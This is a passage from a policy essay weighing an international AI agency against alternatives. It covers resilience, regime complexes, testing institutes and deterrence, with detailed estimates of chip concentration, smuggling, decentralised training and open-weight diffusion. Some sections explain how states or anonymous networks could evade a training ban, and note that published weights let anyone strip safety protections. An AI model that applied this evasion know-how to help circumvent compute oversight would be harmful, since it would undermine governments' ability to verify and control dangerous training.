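Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, which is a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whoever causes it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into handing over a password. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it comes from a criminal or a marketing department. Email filters, browser warnings and better ways of logging in stop the attack at a later stage, and they work equally well whether the criminal used a licensed model, a stolen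 one or none at all. To defend against cyberattacks in the same way, software companies would use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Defending against biological weapons could mean checking who orders synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks sooner.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the nuclear comparison on related grounds. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that comparing it with nuclear weapons encourages governments to overestimate how well they can control the spread of models and draws attention to weapons and away from AI's economic uses. A language model may have millions of customers, far more than a uranium enrichment plant, so a rule designed for the few dangerous ones affects all the others.

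Many resilience measures would be sensible even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. But supporters of an agency can reply that building resilience takes time, and restrictions can provide some. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old software is better off if a model that can attack that software spreads in three years instead of one. Brittleness is a strong objection to relying on restrictions alone, but it is a much weaker objection to using them for a while, since they may be useful even if they eventually fail.

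The second is that a society cannot recover from every harm. It can tolerate email filters that miss one phishing message in a thousand, but it might not recover from a single engineered pandemic. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres made a related argument to the Security Council in November 2026, when he said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Aviation safety involves inspecting aircraft as well as preparing for crashes.

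Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. If AI changes the world over decades, governments can watch problems emerge and build defences in time, and the benefits of an agency seem too small to justify its intrusiveness. If a model could become far more capable than people within a few years, as Scher and colleagues fear, governments might not build resilience in time.

### Would an agency do harm?

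An agency strong enough to stop a dangerous project could stop other projects too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, its staff would know where the chips were, what code each large training run used and which techniques developers wanted to try. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could gain control of such an agency and use it to hold back competitors or keep the best models for itself.

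An agency could also preserve the lead of the countries already ahead, as the Soviet Union feared the Baruch Plan would. An AI agreement that limited new training runs would leave today's leading developers with their existing models and experience, while newcomers waited for permission. Poorer countries may care about this more than about rogue AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in October 2026 that he considered deepening inequality, both between and within countries, the greatest risk. In the candidates' debate reported by Legit.ng, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who has led most of the Security Council's polls, asked for AI to spread faster so that poorer countries would not fall further behind. That goal would be hard to reconcile with an agency mandated to slow the spread of chips.

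Open research could suffer as well. Under the draft agreement, a university group using sixteen H100 chips would pass the approval threshold in about a week, so a ten-day experiment would need the consent of both the American and Chinese governments, unless the agency had exempted that type of work. The rule would also cover some experiments meant to make AI safer, since researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new protection works.

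Supporters point out that a few companies and two governments already make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, and that other countries have almost no say in them, so rejecting an agency would hardly spread power widely. Guterres told the Security Council that power on this scale "cannot go unaccountable", Xinhua reported. The help Belfield proposed for poorer members and the exemption the OpenAI founders proposed for less capable models would also soften an agency's effects on newcomers and open research.

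The best reply may be to choose a weaker agency. A certifying body like the one Trager and colleagues propose would be much harder to abuse, but also less able to stop anyone. I don't think any design avoids this trade-off entirely, so the case for a strong agency depends on how likely and how severe the dangers are.

### A regime complex

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick both predict and recommend a regime complex for AI. Their example is climate policy, which has treaties, a scientific panel, funds for poorer countries, development banks and coalitions of cities, none of them in charge of the rest. Many parts of such a system already exist for AI. The table combines examples from their paper with more recent ones from Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

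| Task | Institution | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | UN scientific panel | Reports on existing research |
| Ethical principles | UNESCO | A recommendation adopted by 193 states in 2021, with tools for assessing a country's readiness |
| Technical standards | International Organization for Standardization | Standards agreed among national standards bodies |
| Uses in particular fields | IAEA and World Health Organization | Work on AI in nuclear science and in health |
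| Autonomous weapons | A group of government experts | Talks towards a binding agreement |
| Help for poorer countries | Global Fund for AI | Support announced by Guterres in July 2026 |

Klein and Patrick give three reasons for working this way. Different bodies can specialise, so health officials can write rules for medical AI while weapons experts discuss weapons. Membership can vary, with every country invited to some discussions and only a few capable or like-minded ones to others. Work can also begin without a treaty, which might take years to negotiate and ratify. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, also recommends expanding this distributed system and giving poorer countries more access to the bodies that write technical standards.

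Some critics of the nuclear model would still add an agency. Afina and Lewis wanted one modelled on the UN's climate panel, possibly as part of the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise the world's radio rules. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does some of what they proposed. Gill sees less need for new law. He told Kommersant that much of the necessary law already exists, for instance in humanitarian and human rights law, and now has to be connected to AI.

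The drawbacks are familiar from other fields. With nobody in charge, two bodies may do the same work while no one is responsible for some other problem. A government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another (known as forum shopping) or found a rival institution. Klein and Patrick suggest agreeing on shared principles first. But they observe that governments already agree on words such as "trustworthy" and "fair" while writing very different laws, so more principles may not help much.

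Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other international regimes to compare centralised and fragmented governance. A central body can have more political power and spares governments the expense of attending many overlapping meetings. It can also be slow, and if it is poorly designed, every part of AI policy suffers at once. Strict rules tend to deter countries from joining, while rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. Forum shopping, in which governments choose the body that suits them, is sometimes a drawback of fragmentation, but it can also let them get around a body that has stopped working. Cihon, Maas and Kemp therefore think that much depends on the design of the central body, which should be adaptable and powerful and have a manageable mandate.

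Supporters of an agency can point out that none of the institutions in the table has the right to examine a frontier model before its release or to count the chips in a data centre. A regime complex could include a body with these rights, so the two ideas are compatible. But somebody would still have to create that body, and it would face every difficulty an agency faces.

### National regulators and testing institutes

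Another alternative is for national governments to keep the power to act but share their methods and results. Afina and Lewis suggest borrowing from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. A developer would release a model in stages, with audits and risk assessments along the way, and would reach more users only if the earlier stages went well. This suits a model that stays on the company's own servers, but does little for an open-weight model, because no one can control its spread after the first public release.

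National testing institutes could support these regulators. They would first agree on a test, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring. Several would then run it on the same model and compare results, and any large differences would reveal problems with the method. Once they trusted one another's work, one institute could test a model on behalf of the rest. If ten institutes each wanted two weeks with a model, this would cut the total testing time from twenty weeks, far too long for most developers, to two.

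A network of national institutes needs no treaty, and each government keeps its own secrets. Institutes can also change their tests much faster than diplomats can amend an agreement. Belfield would start the same way, with national institutes pooling what they learn, so such a network could be a first stage of an agency as well as a substitute for one.

Supporters of an agency reply that cooperation works best among friends, so a network would do little about the mistrust between American and Chinese testers. A company could also withdraw from its voluntary agreement when a test became inconvenient. Abdulrasheed Hussain, a Nigerian policy analyst, told Legit.ng more generally that the most powerful actors may ignore a voluntary framework unless it comes with binding standards and accountability.

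### Deterrence between states

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build AI capable of dominating it, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, possibly by attacking the data centres. If both sides know this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

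Deterrence needs no inspectors or treaty. Each power watches the other with its own intelligence services and punishes a breach itself, so a Security Council veto cannot block enforcement. But each side must recognise when a rival's project has become intolerable. This is harder than detecting nuclear missiles in flight, because a better algorithm is invisible from outside and a large new data centre might be training a superintelligence or serving a popular chatbot. A government could attack a harmless project by mistake or notice a dangerous one too late. Deterrence also does little about a criminal with a stolen model, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine it with controls on chips and weights.

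Supporters of an agency can argue that inspections would make deterrence safer. A government with inspectors inside a rival's data centre has less reason to bomb it on a guess. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues also allows disrupting a dangerous project as a last resort, so it shares a final step with deterrence. The two proposals differ in how much each side would know, and how many chances they would have to settle the matter, before either took that step.

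### Six questions that divide the two sides

Supporters and critics agree about more than their slogans suggest. Most of them want better evidence, common tests and some protection against theft of weights. They part on six questions:

1. How widely is frontier development spread? Belfield counts on a small number of companies and suppliers, while Grossi thinks development is already diffuse enough to make an agency difficult.
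2. What can anyone control once weights can be copied? Supporters would concentrate on training and on large improvements to existing models. Narayanan and Kapoor would assume that capabilities will spread and prepare for it.
3. What could inspectors check? A count of chips might show that a data centre is large without showing what it is doing, and a test can miss a dangerous capability.
4. Who could do the inspecting? An agency, a national institute and a private auditor would all need people whom developers also want to hire, and foreign governments would have to trust their findings.
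5. What would happen after someone found a breach? The answers range from refusing to sell chips to sabotage, and any of them could fail against a powerful state.
6. Would rival powers agree to an agency at all? The White House rejects global governance of AI, and supporters have to explain what could change its mind, or what an agency could achieve without it.

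## How widely is frontier development spread?

Decentralised AI development can mean that many organisations in many countries each develop frontier models, or that someone trains a single model on chips at many separate sites. The first kind gives an agency more parties to negotiate with and inspect. The second may only add buildings to visit, if they all belong to a company the agency already knows, but it could also let strangers who each have a few chips jointly train a model that none of them could train alone.

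### Developers at the frontier

Belfield assumed in 2024 that an agency could focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. He wrote that this assumption would fail if more compute stopped producing better models, electricity proved hard to concentrate in one place, algorithms improved a great deal, or developers learned to train across many sites.

Figures for the end of 2025 support his assumption of a small group. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much computing power five leading developers were using that December. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

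| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly its parent company |
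| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own |

American companies own all five developers. The median estimates of their chip use add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI put the world's working stock of chips at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long new chips take to install, so the five used roughly 40 to 50 per cent of it.

The only other large group of developers is in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* refers to six leading Chinese AI firms, which together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained that they cannot get enough chips, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Counting all six firms as near the frontier is therefore generous, and even then the world total is only eleven.

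The number of developers counted depends heavily on the compute threshold an agency sets. By mid-2025 more than 30 models had been trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, there were between 50 and 100. There are fewer developers than models because one company often has several, but a lower threshold clearly brings in organisations well beyond the eleven.

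### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of that computing power ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

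An agency would need to know who rents hardware, as well as who owns it, to work out who was training what. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and SpaceX, which owns a lot, rents some of it to Anthropic and Google. The agency would also need to list more owners than the six companies Belfield thought sufficient for a basic registry, since those six did not include Oracle, SpaceX or CoreWeave.

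The remaining owners are harder to list. Epoch AI thinks the most important are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave is the largest of these, with 850 megawatts of active data centres, and there are at least dozens of others. Projects that governments support for national reasons made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most of those chips. If frontier development spreads to more organisations, it will probably start with customers like these.

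Even the largest sites hold a small share of the world's AI computing power. In late 2025 the biggest, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 per cent of a world stock of 15.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. However, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and should be treated as lower bounds.

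### Chips that a registry could miss

Smuggling is the largest known gap. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, the paper estimates the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

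Other evidence is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not narrow the range much. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The server listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips each. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its estimate for all of 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, according to Longterm Wiki.

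Customs records provide another check on chip smuggling, because the exporting and importing countries should both record the same shipment. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap supports the other evidence but doesn't prove smuggling by itself.

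ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of China's total AI computing power. One author added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need and got about 2.8 million. The second author acknowledges that both could be wrong, with errors that cancel out. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a total closer to 2 million, and rented Western chips may account for some of the difference.

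China's own production of AI chips is small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, using assumptions it considered very favourable to Huawei, including double the highest public estimate of its 2025 output. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The Council and the Hudson Institute sources argue for keeping or tightening export controls, but their figures are close to Epoch AI's.

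These percentages help show who is ahead, but an agency enforcing a threshold would care about the absolute number of chips. Even the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is more than twice what a very large training run needs.

### A worked example

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, would take about 29,000 H100 chips if it had to finish in 100 days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would then complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

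An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI notes that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. The site would therefore need about 40 megawatts. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, its chips would cost about $900 million. They would amount to a tenth of the chips at one of the largest sites of late 2025 and less than 2 per cent of those OpenAI was using.

Now suppose that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same capability. The table shows the position after two years at three rates of improvement, with the other assumptions unchanged.

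| Case | Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| After two years, falling 1.8-fold a year | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8,800 | 12 MW | $280 million |
| After two years, falling threefold a year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $100 million |
| After two years, falling sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW | $25 million |

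The rate at which language models become more efficient is uncertain. EA Crux Project reports an estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Doubling every eight months means the compute needed falls 2.8-fold each year, close to the threefold figure Scher and colleagues use. The interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so the sixfold case is slightly faster than its upper end. Over two years, uncertainty about the rate makes about a tenfold difference to the number of chips needed, from 8,800 to 800. An agency that set its inspection limit for the slow case could miss every run in the fast one.

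The example leaves out most of a frontier developer's spending. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. An organisation starting from nothing would need many more chips, and people who knew what to try. But a follower can read about methods that someone else paid to discover, and it would need fewer of the newer chips to do the same work.

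The compute requirement is falling for a fixed capability, but the frontier keeps moving up, and the compute used in the largest runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. An agency that oversaw only the newest and largest models might therefore deal with the same few companies for years, while one that tried to keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading would have to watch a growing number of possible developers. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 could in principle support about 540 runs like the one in the example at once. If the requirement fell threefold a year, the same chips could support about 4,900 equivalent runs two years later. The stock of chips is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

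### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the other kind of decentralisation. A large cloud company can spread one training run over several of its own data centres, or a community can train a model together over the internet.

Both usually begin with data-parallel training. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the next batch of text. It uses that part to calculate a gradient, a list of how far to raise or lower every weight. The sites exchange their gradients, average them and make the same change to their copies before starting the next batch. In a single data centre, the chips often do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

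Sites training a model together have to wait for each other's gradients, and a gradient is about as large as the model. Epoch AI considers training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last around 5,000 years.

A rich company can build faster connections between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, using 10 gigawatts in total and connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds, and the sites would exchange gradients in a quarter of a second. This would require links 30 times faster than a major transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about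 $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Google has split a training run between neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Companies would spread out mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity, a problem Belfield foresaw. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single campuses while they can get the power. This version of dispersal does little to hide a frontier run. The smallest site in the design uses 300 megawatts, seven times as much as the whole run in the worked example, and one company would still be responsible for all 23 sites.

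### How sites can train mostly alone

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, reduces how often the sites have to communicate. Each site starts a round with the same weights and trains by itself on its own text for a fixed number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments. Only then do the sites compare results. If θ₀ is the set of weights at the start of the round and θₘ is the set at site m at the end, the average change across M sites is:

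Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ₀ − θₘ)

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change, Δ, is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum, which carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds. If recent rounds all pushed the weight down, it will fall below 0.92. Douillard and colleagues found that this method produced much better models than simple averaging.

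With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data, with a small loss in quality. Later versions send the weights a fragment at a time while training continues, and round the numbers to fewer digits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, lets sites train at different speeds. Once enough sites are ready, a central program collects their updates and gives more weight to those from sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

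Google's main reason for dividing training among separate groups of chips is reliability. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a conventional system did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86 per cent. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and reports that models trained this way performed as well as conventionally trained ones. Large companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve methods that would also help someone avoid inspection.

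Splitting a training run across more sites makes it less efficient. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. That would be expensive for a company, but a group trying to evade a ban might accept the cost.

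### The largest public runs so far

Several groups have used these methods to train models over the internet. The table lists four of the largest or most recent runs. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant are estimated with the usual rule of thumb, from the number of weights in each model and the number of text fragments it was trained on.

| Run | Weights | Text fragments | Training compute | Who could take part |
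|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Anyone with suitable chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | Anyone, after an initial phase |

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest run of its kind. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) later made the same claim for its own run. At least 70 participants joined that run at some point, and about 17 contributed to an average round. Each needed at least one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore busy about 94 per cent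 of the time, even though the connections were no faster than those in many homes.

Nobody had to approve the participants. A validating program tested whether each update improved the model and rewarded the useful ones through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so the organisers did not need to know who anyone was. This anonymity is a bigger problem for an agency than the size of the model, because inspectors might know that a forbidden run was under way without knowing who was taking part. Each participant's server was also close to the limit of 16 H100s in the draft by Scher and colleagues, since a B200 does roughly the work of two H100s. Their rule for linked chips would still cover the servers, but someone would first have to find them. The Covenant run did have one point of control, because participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from a single American company,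 Cloudflare.

*Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis run, which lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The organisers divided the model into stages and ran them on different machines, so a participant did not need enough memory for the whole model. Owners of ordinary gaming chips could eventually take part in such runs, and a registry of data-centre chips would not cover their hardware.

None of the four was near the frontier. Grok 4, the largest known model in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a thousand times more than Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* judged that people would have enjoyed using such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

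### How far decentralised training could go

Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale. Starting from INTELLECT-1, stronger compression would in theory allow a model eight times larger. Larger models also need more text, so the run would use about 64 times more compute. Overlapping communication with training could add another factor of four. Nobody has yet tested all these techniques together at scale, and some may not combine well.

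Finding enough chips looks harder. In December 2025 the largest active training network had about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a frontier data centre. Epoch AI compares such networks with two earlier projects in which people pooled their computers. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, could at its peak have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin pays its participants directly, and a training network would probably need a similarly reliable way of making money to grow that large.

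The compute used in public decentralised training runs grew about twentyfold a year between 2020 and 2025, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI does not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade. The 2026 runs in the table support that view. The twentyfold trend implied a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, and Covenant used only a twentieth of that. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes an ambitious plan for the same network, but the plan is weak evidence that decentralised runs will catch up, because the hard part is finding the chips.

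When volunteer networks could match today's frontier models may matter more to an agency than whether they ever catch up with the frontier. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a run the size of Covenant's could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five years, or about three years if it fell sixfold, even if volunteer networks never grew. The losses from spreading the work would delay this somewhat, and growth in the networks would bring it forward.

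A ban on large training runs could also cause development to spread out. Companies that can train openly have little reason to scatter their chips, but a state trying to evade the ban would have a strong reason to do so. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect such a state to divide the work among many small or medium-sized sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each. They conclude that an agency might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and that it should track chips rather than search for buildings. A state also has advantages that volunteers lack, such as money, secrecy and its own fibre network.

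### What a training threshold leaves out

Developers continue to improve models after the initial large training run, in what they call post-training. The count so far is based on that first run alone. In post-training, developers might show a model examples of good answers, or have it attempt many problems and reinforce the methods that worked. Organisations that could never train a frontier model from scratch can do this to an open-weight one.

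Post-training can take very little compute. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot using 14.8 billion text fragments, about 1.3 per cent of the amount used in the original training. That took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below even the lowest limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The chatbot scored 26.3 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama 2's chatbot, though some of that advantage may have come from the original training.

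Reinforcement learning on practice problems can use much more compute, but it is easier to spread out. Separate machines can attempt problems without waiting for one another, using slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect, the company that trained INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI reports that the machines attempting the problems used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If more of a model's ability comes from this kind of training, slow connections will be less of an obstacle to decentralised training.

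Inference also adds to capability. A developer can let a model reason for longer, have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, or run thousands of copies at once, and none of this counts as training. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement might one day have to cover inference and post-training. An agency would then have to watch many more organisations, because far more run large models than train them.

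### How many actors an agency would face

If an agency dealt only with the largest new models, it could start with about eleven developers and the cloud companies that rent them chips. The number of developers might stay near eleven for some years, because the cost of competing at the frontier keeps rising.

If the agency had to cover everyone able to carry out the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example, it would already need a longer list. CoreWeave's data centres alone could power about twenty such runs at once. There are also dozens of smaller cloud companies and a growing number of government-backed projects, so several dozen capable organisations seems a reasonable guess. Many of them have never trained a large model and may not want to, but they could rent their chips to someone who wants to.

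After two years of threefold improvement, anyone with $100 million for chips could attempt a model of the same capability. Hundreds of organisations could plausibly do so. A buyer could get the 3,200 chips needed from three average server listings of the kind CNAS found in China, or from one listing in the sixfold case. This growth in the number of potential developers is another reason to doubt Belfield's patience about inspections, since a few developers would become many before a slow agency finished negotiating and started work.

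The number of countries with frontier developers should grow more slowly than the number of companies. About 82 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, so many new developers would probably fall under the authority of one of those governments. That helps a certifying agency most, because national regulators would deal with the extra companies. This concentration would also make American and Chinese cooperation more important to an agency as development spreads.

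## What can be controlled once weights can be copied?

An agency that counts chips and developers can work out who can make a frontier model, but keeping track of the model afterwards is much harder. The French company Mistral AI's open-weight model of November 2026 has 1.05 trillion weights, according to *Mistral Large 4* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.05 terabytes. A 10-gigabit network link can carry that in 14 minutes, and a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take about 39 hours.

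The copy can run on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128, which is enough to hold the model and leave 78 gigabytes for users' conversations. Anyone short of memory can round each weight to half a byte, which halves the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would exempt clusters from monitoring if they have no more computing power and memory than 16 H100s. Those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a server holding all of Mistral Large 4 would be just under the limit.

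Enriched uranium is much easier to track than model weights because it is scarce and leaves traces that inspectors can measure. Producing a second batch takes as much work as the first. If someone removes 25 kilograms from a store, an inspector who weighs the rest will notice. Copying a model's weights, however, leaves the original file intact. An inspector can calculate a digital fingerprint to confirm that the file on a server is the declared model, but cannot tell from that file how many copies exist elsewhere.

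A developer can lose control of a capability in three ways. The developer may publish the weights, someone may steal them, or a competitor may distill the model, which means training a new model on its answers.

### Publication

Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models of 2026, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The leading open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by months rather than years. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

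Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. For each new open-weight model, it found an older closed model that did about equally well and counted the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2, from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for cyber skills, based on GLM-5.3.

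| Estimate | Capability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, partly because the two organisations use different tests. The true gap may also be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as wide as the public tests show. If the same were true of Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" between Kimi K3 and the best American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese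 AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kimi K3 did not seem to repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart tested it on flaws in the Chrome browser, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. But *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned at the end of September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has campaigned for export controls on chips, so its warning needs independent support. Epoch AI's October estimate gives it some, since the first Mythos model was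 then about six months old.

The exact lag matters less to an agency than the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. Anyone who has them can remove the protections the developer built into the model.

### Theft

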